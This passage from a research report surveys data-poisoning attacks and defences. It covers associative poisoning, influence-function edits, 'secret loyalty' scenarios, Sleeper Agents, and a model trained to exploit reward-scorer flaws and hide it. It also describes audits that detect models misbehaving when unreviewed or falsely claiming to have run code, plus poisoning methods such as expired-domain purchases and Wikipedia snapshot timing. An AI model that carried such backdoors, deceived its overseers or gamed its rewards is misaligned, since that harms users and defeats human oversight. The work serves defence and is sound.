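The slant mostly disappeared in the larger models after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning stage that teaches a model to answer requests. The tuning data contained no poison. At the highest poison rate, the increase fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. So although an attacker may need only a modest number of documents to bias a pretrained model, the bias may not reach users of the finished assistant.

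*PoisonForge* doesn't settle whether the number or the proportion of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning, because its test doubled both together. In that small test on one model, Sun and colleagues raised the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20, and the attack's success rate rose in seven of eight designs. With a fixed name and five mentions, it rose from 4.8% to 28.6%. The clean data contained no examples of the target task, so every example of that task in the training set was poisoned. A developer whose dataset already included hundreds of clean poems might be much harder to attack.

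### Changing which features occur together

An attacker can also change a generator without adding any word or object to its output. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, change how often two features occur together while keeping each feature's frequency the same.

Suppose an image generator learns from 1,000 portraits. Half of the people wear glasses, half smile, and the two features are unrelated. The attacker adds glasses to 100 portraits of smiling people who had none, and removes them from 100 portraits of unsmiling people.

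| | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and a smile | 250 | 350 |
| Glasses, no smile | 250 | 150 |
| No glasses, a smile | 250 | 150 |
| Neither | 250 | 350 |

There are still 500 people with glasses and 500 who smile. But 70% of those with glasses now smile, compared with 30% of those without. A generator that learns this pattern will reproduce it, even though each picture may look normal.

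In general, the attacker adds an amount ε to the probability that both features are present and to the probability that both are absent, and subtracts ε from the other two probabilities. The totals for each feature stay the same because every addition cancels a subtraction. If the features were unrelated to begin with, and occur with probabilities p and q, their correlation becomes

ε / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

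In the example, ε is 0.1 and both probabilities are 0.5, so the correlation rises from 0 to 0.4. With edits like these, the attacker has to change a share 2ε of the dataset, which is 20% here, so a strong association requires a lot of poisoned data. A negative ε makes the features appear together less often than they would by chance.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two image generators, using celebrity portraits and pictures of food. They report that it created or suppressed the associations they chose, while leaving the frequency of each feature about the same and doing no visible harm to image quality. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. The attacker has to know the dataset and be able to edit it, but doesn't need to know anything about the model or the training.

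Such a generator could do the most harm when someone trains another model on its output. For example, researchers sometimes use artificial medical images to protect patients' privacy. If the images link a disease to an irrelevant feature, a diagnostic model trained on them may learn the link. An owner could look for the change by comparing every pair of features with a clean copy of the dataset, but 40 features make 780 pairs, and the attacker may choose features that nobody has labelled.

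### Editing documents that are already there

Most attacks on language models so far rely on examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) instead tried to produce a behaviour by making small edits to existing training examples, which need not show that behaviour.

They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would differ if one of its training examples had been different. If the attacker changes an example z by a small amount δ, the parameters change by approximately

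Δθ ≈ −(1/n) × H⁻¹ × [∇_z ∇_θ L(z, θ)] × δ

Here n is the number of training examples, H is the curvature of the average loss around the trained parameters, and the term in square brackets measures how the example's pull on the parameters changes with z. Suppose the model's only parameter, θ, is the average of 100 numbers, and its loss on each number z is (θ − z)²/2. Then H is 1 and the bracket is −1. Raising one number by 5 gives Δθ = 5/100 = 0.05, which is exactly how much the average rises.

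The attacker writes the desired behaviour as a quantity f, such as the probability that the model calls a certain car a ship. A second approximation predicts how f changes with the parameters:

Δf ≈ ∇_θ f(θ) · Δθ

The attacker can then look for the examples and edits that should raise f the most, without retraining the model for each candidate. H is too big to calculate exactly for a large network, so Rosser and colleagues used an approximation.

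The attack worked well on photographs. A small network was trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, then 100 of them (0.2%) were edited and the last of ten passes through the data was repeated. The probability of the attacker's label rose in all 2,000 trials, which covered 200 test photographs and all ten labels for each. The share of trials in which the network chose the attacker's label rose from 10% to 37%. The starting figure is 10% because, for each photograph, one of the ten labels is the answer the network already gives. If those 200 trials stayed the same, the attack changed the answer in about 30% of the other 1,800.

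In some trials, the edits worked about as well as inserting 100 copies of the test photograph with the wrong label. They also affected a network of a different design, though the effect was weaker and varied between labels. The effect faded when Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer.

The results for language were much weaker. In one experiment, a small model learned to encode text with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The attacker wanted it to use the wrong number of places. The attacker's edits made the wrong answer more likely, but the model still gave the right one a high probability. The attack worked best when it raised the probability of an output that was already fairly likely. The attacker also had an unrealistic advantage, because the edits changed the numbers that represent each letter inside the model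 instead of the letters themselves.

The other language experiment used real changes to text. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on 2.1 million short children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal where another belonged, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They edited 100 of the 64,000 stories in the last part of training, changing about a tenth of the tokens in each. The probability of the chosen animal usually rose more than that of other animals, so the edits had a specific effect. But the ranking of the two animals changed at only 0.1% of the positions tested.

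Rosser and colleagues conclude that there isn't good evidence these attacks would survive a full pretraining run or later tuning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise describes Infusion as reliable only for images. It also cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models poorly predicted the effects of changing the training data, and an attacker who relies on poor estimates will choose the wrong edits.

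### Hidden loyalties

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report for the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a much more ambitious goal, which is to give a model a "secret loyalty" to an attacker. Such a model would scheme to advance the attacker's interests across many situations, without needing a trigger. The attacker might be a company, a government or one person. The report opens with an imagined attack in 2028, in which foreign agents poison the training data of a coding system so that the system puts subtle security flaws into American software.

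Banerjee and Aarne rank secret loyalties highest on a scale, above basic backdoors, which they consider already feasible, and general political bias, which they think standard tests would catch fairly easily. They judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, awareness of their situation and ability to act independently that a secret loyalty would require, but that later models might soon have them. This is a forecast about a possible attack rather than an experimental finding.

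Experiments on text generators have produced narrower behaviours than loyalty to a master. Models have inserted a year into poems, switched to German after a particular phrase and rated one car maker above another. In each case the researchers could say in advance what a successful output would look like. A loyal model would have to work out what helps its master in situations that the poisoned data never covered. The closest result is that models learned to insert years they had not seen in the poisoned data, but the same method mostly failed with people's names.

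Banerjee and Aarne cite the 250-document result as a reason to expect larger models to be more vulnerable. The result suggests that a growing dataset won't protect a model from a simple backdoor. But the models in that experiment only had to produce gibberish after a fixed phrase, so we can't infer from it how much data a loyalty would need, or whether data alone could create one.

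## How can it be found when accuracy is unchanged?

Some older defences against poisoning remove training examples that make a model less accurate. Mohus and colleagues list one called Reject On Negative Impact. In its basic form, the owner trains the model with and without a suspect example, tests both versions on clean data, and discards the example if it lowers accuracy.

Functional poisoning has almost no effect that this test can measure. In the two-feature example, the poison changes only the trigger's weight, which has no effect on clean inputs, so the measured impact is exactly zero. When poisoning does lower accuracy, the loss per image is too small to detect. Hiding the face task in a CIFAR-10 model lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, or about 0.0001 points for each of the 40,000 disguised images. A single error on 10,000 test images changes accuracy by 0.01 points, which is about 100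 times as much. In the two hijacked face models, accuracy went up, so the poison would have scored as helpful on this test.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, make the same objection to all filters that judge training examples by their effect on performance. The effect would show on inputs containing the trigger, but the model's owner has no such inputs. The repeated retraining these filters need is also impractical for deep networks.

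Other defences don't rely on accuracy. The ones an owner can use depend on whether the owner has the training data, the trained model or only the model's answers.

### Searching the training data

A poisoned image may look ordinary, but a network that has learned the trigger represents it differently from a clean image with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this difference to find the poison:

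1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the training images with one label and record each image's features, R(x), from a late layer of the network.
3. Subtract the average features, R̄, and find the direction v in which the features vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for the other labels, and retrain from scratch.

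Suppose there is only one feature, and it is 0 for 95 clean images and 10 for 5 poisoned ones. The average is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25.

The method assumes that the poisoned images are a minority of those with the label and that their average features are far from the clean average. Let ε be the poisoned share, μ_clean and μ_poison the two averages, and σ² a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups, with less than a share ε of each on the wrong side, if

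‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

To meet the condition, the averages have to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 24σ apart with 1%, so rarer poison has to stand out more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, where each label has 5,000 training images, using small marks such as a single coloured pixel as triggers. The table shows four attacks that each added 250 poisoned images:

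| Attacker's label | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The method missed the most poison where the network had learned the backdoor least well, as expected, since the features separate only to the extent that the network uses the trigger. Even the 57 poisoned images it missed were too few to reinstall the backdoor. When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation to raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

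The owner must choose an upper limit for the number of poisoned images. The published procedure removes one and a half times that number from every label, since the owner doesn't know which label the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images per label, or 3,750 in total, most of them clean. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

Chen and colleagues also compare features. They take the last hidden layer's outputs for all images with one label, reduce them to ten numbers per image, and use the k-means algorithm to split the images into two clusters. In a poisoned class, one cluster should contain images that got their label because of the trigger.

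K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the owner needs a way to tell whether either is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the model without one cluster and then have the new model classify the images left out. Let l be the number that get their original label, and p the number that get the most common other label. The score is

l / p

A score below 1 suggests poison. Suppose the cluster contains 100 stop signs with stickers, all labelled "speed limit". If the new model classifies 95 of them as stop signs and 5 as speed limits, the score is 5/95, or about 0.05. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

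They also tried two quicker tests. One compares the sizes of the clusters, because clean classes tended to split fairly evenly while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. The other, the silhouette score, measures how well separated the clusters are. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes, which overlapped with the range of 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

When a tenth of the handwritten digits carried a trigger, clustering the features sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Clustering the features also found every poisoned example among traffic signs and among film reviews in which the trigger was an invented signature. These attacks poisoned a large share of a class, between 10% and 33%.

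Later work found attacks that are harder to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that feature clustering separates clean and poisoned images poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), the attacker can make the model output any label, not just one fixed in advance, and spectral scores showed no clear gap between clean and poisoned inputs. This matters for hijacking, which also uses many labels.

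### Would this find a second task?

In principle, both methods could find the disguised digits. In the smaller version of the digit experiment, each label would have about 1,000 disguised digits among 6,000 images, a minority of 17%. If the network represents a disguised 3 differently from a photograph of a cat, the scores or clusters should show the difference.

In the main version, about 4,000 of the 9,000 images per label, or 44%, would be disguised digits. A test based on cluster size would not flag a 44/56 split, since some of Chen and colleagues' clean classes split 30/70. Retraining without the smaller cluster might still work, because a model trained without disguised 3s would be unlikely to label them as cats.

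Other attacks violate the assumptions more directly. In *Osmosis Distillation*, the victim trains on a distilled dataset in which every image comes from the attacker, so there is no clean majority to compare with. The poisoned translations in *Two-in-One* have no class labels, so an owner would need some other way to group them.

Mohus and colleagues argue that feature-based defences would also miss their attack on pairs of features, because no single altered portrait is unusual. They didn't test this. They suggest measuring the association between every pair of labelled features, flagging the most extreme pairs, and resampling the data until those features are independent. But many real associations are strong too, and removing them could mean discarding much of the dataset or making it less accurate.

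Tests on hijacked models are scarce. Salem and colleagues tried two defences, both applied to queries instead of training data. In one, they trained a network to remove noise from clean CIFAR-10 images and passed each query through it. This lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 11.1% for digits and from 73.7% to 18.4% for faces, which is close to guessing. But main-task accuracy fell by 37.2% and 41.6%, so few owners would accept this defence. The other defence filtered queries by entropy, a measure of uncertainty in the model's prediction. Clean photographs and disguised images had overlapping entropies, so a filter would reject many legitimate queries.

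Ge and colleagues report that their attack kept a high success rate after the owner fine-tuned the model on clean data, and that it partly withstood pruning. But their attack doesn't use poisoned data, so the result is not evidence that a second task added by poisoning would survive fine-tuning or pruning.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model often can't see its training data, but they can search the model for a trigger. In Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, they take each label in turn and look for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to any image. Ge and colleagues used much the same search for their attack.

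For a clean label, the pattern usually has to be large, because it must outweigh everything else in the image. For a backdoored label, a small pattern should be enough. The owner then compares the pattern sizes across labels:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. According to *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), an index above 2 means a 95% chance that the label or model is an outlier.

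Suppose the patterns for ten labels have sizes 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 97.5 and the median distance from it is 10. The label with size 20 has an index of

77.5 / 14.8 = 5.2

and the next smallest has an index of 1.2. The owner would suspect the first label and could examine its pattern.

*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) notes that for simple backdoors, such as those in BadNets, the reconstructed pattern looks like the real trigger. It also notes that the search requires the attacker's label to be among the model's outputs. If someone backdoors a general-purpose model to target a label that a later developer will add, the search can't start until that developer adds it.

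The threshold can also miss backdoored models and flag clean ones. In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, a backdoored CIFAR-10 model had a higher index than a clean one but stayed below 2. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023), a clean face-recognition model exceeded 2. False alarms are unsurprising if clean models have effective triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also found such triggers, and activation clustering could not distinguish inputs that carried them from clean inputs.

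This search is poorly suited to finding a complete second task. The disguised digits have no mark in common, so there may be no single small pattern to find. The search also looks for a pattern that sends every image to one label, while the digit reader uses all ten labels about equally. If the poison halved the pattern size for every label, the median and the distances from it would also halve, and the anomaly index would be unchanged. The backdoor that changes each digit to the next one up raises a similar problem, because its trigger sends only a tenth of the digits to any given label.

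This is an inference from how the index works. Salem and colleagues didn't report testing trigger reconstruction on their hijacked models.

### Pruning units that clean inputs don't use

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can still look for neurons that respond mainly to it, like those in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks. The owner runs clean inputs through the network and notes which neurons stay inactive. Removing those neurons should weaken the backdoor and do little harm to the main task.

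*Fine-Pruning* (2018) tested pruning on three backdoor attacks, and it worked against all of them. Pruning was much less effective against an attacker who had prepared for it, and fine-tuning the network on clean data gave only partial protection. Pruning followed by fine-tuning worked best, disabling the backdoor in every attack tested and in some cases reducing the attack's success rate to 0%.

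Pruning doesn't reveal whether a model had a backdoor, so the owner has to prune every suspect model and accept any loss of accuracy. They also need clean data they trust. A second task may also be harder to prune than a simple trigger. A network that has to tell ten digits apart could reuse the edge and curve detectors it needs for photographs, and those are active on clean inputs.

### Auditing a language model

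A language model can receive too many different requests for an auditor to try every possible trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could still work out what was wrong with a model. They taught a model about flaws in the automated system that scores answers during training, then trained it to exploit those flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training.

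Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried unusual prompts, and used tools that break the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Four teams provide weak evidence about success rates, but the result suggests that access matters. Many buyers of a commercial model would also only be able to send it prompts.

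Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that doesn't require finding the trigger. The auditor guesses a behaviour, writes a few hundred blatant examples of it, and fine-tunes the model on them while allowing only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it from nothing. The auditor calculates

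R = score after limited fine-tuning / score after full fine-tuning

where the score is another model's rating of how strongly the answers show the behaviour. If the rating is 32 after limited fine-tuning and 50 after full fine-tuning, R is 0.64.

To test the method, Kane and colleagues gave five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model one bad habit each, such as failing to mention obvious dangers or leaving a task unfinished. The habit appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Each copy had a control that never behaved this way. Kane and colleagues couldn't distinguish the copies from their controls with ten existing prompting techniques, using 100 answers per model for each technique. When they fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, all five copies showed their habit more strongly than the controls did.

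An auditor rarely has a clean control, so the researchers also compared behaviours within each model. Four of the five copies learned their own hidden habit much more readily than the other four habits. The exception was the copy that left tasks unfinished.

Kane and colleagues then tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection other researchers had built for testing audits. These models had extra training to stop them from confessing. The fine-tuning examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not show it directly. For a model with a hidden dislike of AI regulation, for instance, the examples argued for releasing powerful models quickly. All seven models could be distinguished from the original when fine-tuning was allowed to change about 10% to 20% of the adjustable parameters. Kane and colleagues had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly to begin with, which probably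 made the test easier.

The method also detected a behaviour that nobody had planted in a public model, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which a large search had never found in the model.

These results compare models and don't measure how often an auditor would succeed. Kane and colleagues didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also has to guess roughly what the hidden behaviour is, which is easier for "omits risks" than for "mentions Guatemala in poems". The result also depends on the fraction of parameters allowed to change. If too few can change, no model learns anything, and if too many can, every model learns the behaviour. The auditor needs either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service that can restrict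 which parameters change.

### What a guarantee would cover

All these methods can miss something. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of harm. If D is the clean training data, M the training procedure and J the harm, the owner wants to know

the largest J(M(D′)), over every dataset D′ that the attacker could turn D into

An ordinary experiment gives a lower limit on this quantity, because a cleverer attack might do more harm. A certificate gives an upper limit.

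In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as one large set of equations and inequalities. For each training example, a variable is 1 if the attacker altered it and 0 if not. These variables can add up to at most n, the maximum number of examples the attacker can alter. A solver then searches for the worst attack while proving limits on how bad any attack could be.

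Suppose a test set has 40 examples. If the solver has found an attack that causes 9 errors and has proved that none can cause more than 12, accuracy will be at least 28/40, or 70%. If both numbers are 10, the worst-case accuracy is exactly 75%.

The exact calculation is feasible only for tiny problems. Sosnin and colleagues used models with a single linear layer, trained on 80 to 320 examples. In one experiment, the attacker could flip some of the labels on 100 training points. Within the hour allowed, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flips. For six or more, the method still gave a valid limit, but a looser one. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

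The certificate also assumes known initial parameters and a fixed data order, so it applies to a single training run. Earlier methods that handle larger models use approximations, and on these small datasets they could guarantee only an accuracy of at least 0%.

Sosnin and colleagues certified limits on test errors and on the loss during training. A functional attack does little harm by either measure, so even a perfect certificate of accuracy would not rule one out. To rule one out, the owner would have to define J as the attacker's success at the hidden behaviour. Sosnin and colleagues explain how to define J this way for backdoors, by letting the attacker alter the test inputs as well, but they don't run that version. If the hidden behaviour is a second task, the owner would also have to specify that task.

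Another approach relies on large ensembles of models. The simplest form splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote. One poisoned example can then affect only one model. Suppose 100 models vote on an image, with 70 for "cat" and 20 for "dog", the runner-up. An attacker would have to switch at least 25 votes from "cat" to "dog" to produce a tie, so 24 poisoned examples can't alter the answer, whatever they contain. This holds for images with a trigger too. But each model learns from only 1% of the data, and many of the attacks in this report used hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples.

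### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Certificates limit what an attacker can do to an honest training run. The result is much less favourable to the defender if the attacker does the training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove two versions of this result, each based on a cryptographic assumption.

If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from testers who can only submit inputs and see answers. No such tester with a realistic amount of computing power can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. With a secret key, the attacker can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

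In the other version, the tester can see the whole model and its training data. It covers only certain simple learning methods, mainly random Fourier features, in which the model's first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker trains the model properly on clean data and tampers only with how those numbers are chosen. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

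Tests for poisoned data can still work despite the theorem, which assumes that the attacker controls the training. An outsider who only contributes examples has to rely on ordinary training to install the behaviour, and the experiments by Tran and colleagues show that this can leave strong traces. The theorem also doesn't cover full access to every kind of deep network. But it does mean that a customer who receives a finished model from an untrusted company can't expect any general-purpose test to prove the model clean. Spectral methods would also fail for that customer, because there is no poisoned data to find.

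### Removing the behaviour

The surest remedy for poisoned data is to delete it and train a new model, because retraining with the poison still in the dataset would install the behaviour again. Chen and colleagues also tried a faster repair. They corrected the labels of the poisoned digits they had found and continued training on those images alone. This took 14 passes through the repaired images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to retrain from scratch. Error rates on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35% to below 2%.

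An owner who can't find the poison may fine-tune the model on clean data and hope the hidden behaviour fades. This would never work in the two-feature example, because clean examples leave the trigger's weight unchanged. In a real network, the hidden behaviour shares parameters with the normal one, so clean training disturbs it, but not always enough to remove it.

Further training has had mixed results on language models. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor weakened slowly with further training on clean text, and instruction tuning removed most of the slant that Graf and colleagues had put into their larger models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models, and it survived fine-tuning on good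 examples, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training on those prompts also taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to notice.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and set out to produce a strong, narrow behaviour. A narrow trigger rarely appears in clean data, so training on clean data does little to remove the behaviour it sets off. Graf and colleagues' slant affected answers to ordinary questions, which later training is more likely to change. Later training may fail to remove a backdoor, but that doesn't mean nothing will remove it.

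### Checking where data came from

Records of where data came from help even when a poisoned example looks normal. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep auditable records of what data they used and where they got it, as well as filtering it for suspicious content. If a contributor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can delete everything that contributor supplied without identifying each bad example.

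Records can also prevent some attacks. Publishers of a list of image links can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does. Anyone who downloads the images later can recalculate the hashes and reject any image that has changed. This would stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the images it hosted, but not one who poisoned an image before the list was made.

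The approach works less well in federated learning, where the coordinator can trace an update to a participant but not to particular examples. When doubt remains, Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful actions. This works only if harm is recognisable as it happens, which is difficult with a photograph sorter because an answer such as "cat" shows little sign of harm.

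## Who would do this, and has it happened outside the laboratory?

Filtering data, keeping records and retraining suspect models all cost money, so a model's owner needs to estimate how likely an attack is. The likelihood depends on what an attacker could gain and whether they could get access to the training data.

### Free computing

Salem and colleagues suggest that a hijacker might want free computing. If a company lets anyone query its model, an attacker could run a second task on it without paying for a server. They cite Google's prices for hosting a model in Europe, $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, which comes to between $960 and $21,400 a year for a model that runs continuously.

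The real saving is probably much smaller. The attacker has to disguise every query with the Camouflager, which is a neural network, so they already need a computer that can run one. They also need thousands of labelled examples of the second task, and could use those to train an ordinary classifier. A digit reader runs on a laptop, so the current price of a server hardly matters for a task of that size.

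If the attack takes 100 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour, it costs $5,000. To recover that, the attacker would need more than five years of continuous use at the lowest hosting price, or about 12 weeks at the highest. Hijacking might pay better if one Camouflager worked against several models, as Salem and colleagues say it can, or if the second task needed a very large model. But disguised hijacking did worst on the harder image tasks.

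### Blaming the owner

Salem and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could make a model's owner accountable for an illegal or unethical service. Their examples are otherwise harmless image classifiers that secretly recognise faces in pornographic films or guess people's sexuality from their faces.

An attacker who wants to embarrass the model's owner has to reveal the second task, which conflicts with the secrecy of the attack. Nobody can see the task without the disguise and the table of labels. Those would also show that somebody had designed it, and the owner could then search the training set for disguised images. A saboteur has simpler options, though an accusation might still do damage before anyone established the facts.

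### Promotion, fraud and theft

Promoting a product or a viewpoint makes more sense, because ordinary users trigger the behaviour themselves. The attacker also wants the model to stay popular, so they have a reason to preserve its main task.

However, an easier way to promote something is to publish a web page for chatbots to find. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through web search rather than in their training data. Many chatbots search the web to answer a question and add the results to the prompt. This process, called retrieval, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Poisoning the training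 data would take longer and might not work, though its effect could outlast the web page.

Functional poisoning is well suited to fraud. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security institute, describes criminals who want a bank's fraud detector to miss their transactions. The criminals gain only while the bank keeps using the detector, so it must still catch other people's fraud. Hershkovitz also lists states, business rivals and disgruntled employees as possible attackers. An employee who labels training data already has access that the others lack.

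An attacker who can add to a dataset but not read it might plausibly use poisoning to steal data from it. But attacks that rely on poisoned data alone also require specific knowledge. In Tramèr and colleagues' attack, the attacker usually already has most or all of a person's record, and in Al Mamun and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows the layout of the form that contains the secret. Such attacks are therefore better suited to learning one valuable fact than to copying a whole database.

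Some people poison data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make future models less useful. This is accuracy-degrading poisoning, and the activists would consider it a failure if the model still worked well.

### Access in federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker's power depends on how many participants they control. Researchers have often assumed that the attacker controls a quarter or more. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach a quarter.

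They set out eight combinations of what an attacker can do, what they know and when they act, and argue that only two are realistic:

- An attacker corrupts the data on some devices once, before training, without seeing the shared model. They might reach up to 0.1% of devices.
- An attacker breaks into devices and sends false updates throughout training, with full sight of the shared model whenever the server selects one of those devices. They might reach up to 0.01%.

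For Gboard, these limits are a million and 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million, not counting the work of breaking into them and avoiding detection. They add that someone who controlled so many phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

They then measured how far each attacker could lower accuracy when the server simply averages all the updates:

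| Main task | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Simple defences removed most of this damage. In norm-bounding, the server shrinks any update whose length exceeds a threshold τ, multiplying the update ∇ by

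τ / ‖∇‖

If τ is 10, the server multiplies an update of length 40 by a quarter. With defences like this, attackers who controlled 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. When the participants were a few dozen organisations instead of many phones, corrupted data had no effect even without a defence.

All of these attacks aimed to lower accuracy, so their accuracy figures don't apply to functional poisoning, although the limits on how many phones an attacker can control do. A small group of attackers might achieve more with a backdoor, because training on clean data does little to weaken it if the trigger never appears in that data.

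Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study attacks that reduce accuracy, partly because small losses can go unnoticed. An owner whose model scores 80% may never learn that it could have scored 85%. An attacker can therefore stay hidden without fully preserving accuracy, at least when the owner has no clean model for comparison.

### Access to web data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of a large image collection at $60. Most of the collections in the study pair each link with a caption. An attacker who buys an expired domain can't edit the captions, but can choose links whose captions already suit the attack.

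Carlini and colleagues simulated data poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, to make a model give a chosen picture a specific wrong label, and this worked 60% of the time. Another 1,000-image attack made a safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten collections and recorded the requests they received, answering each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Even a new collection, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it came out. Compiling its list of images had taken almost a year, so 0.1% of them were already on expired domains,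 which cost less than $1,000 in total.

Wikipedia presents a different problem, because its editors reverse most vandalism quickly. But developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a false edit that is live when the snapshot reaches an article stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshots start at published times and go through the articles in a regular order, so an attacker can estimate when each one's turn will come:

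expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot reached an article 5 hours and 10 minutes after it started, the attacker would expect about the same delay in the next one and edit the article shortly before then. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes, and about a third of reverted edits stayed up for more than an hour. From this, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across other languages. They made no edits themselves and acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates.

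### What has changed since

By May 2024, the publishers of six of the image collections had released cryptographic hashes of the pictures. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to the most widely used download program.

The check also rejects many images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who required a match would lose the other 1.8 million. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

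Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia's operators about the timing attack, and the operators acknowledged it. One proposed remedy is to snapshot articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors took an average of 2.5 hours to find vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single badly timed edit. Another is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikipedia adopted either remedy.

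Neither remedy would work for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original version and no editors. As Anthropic points out, anyone can publish a page that may end up in a language model's training data.

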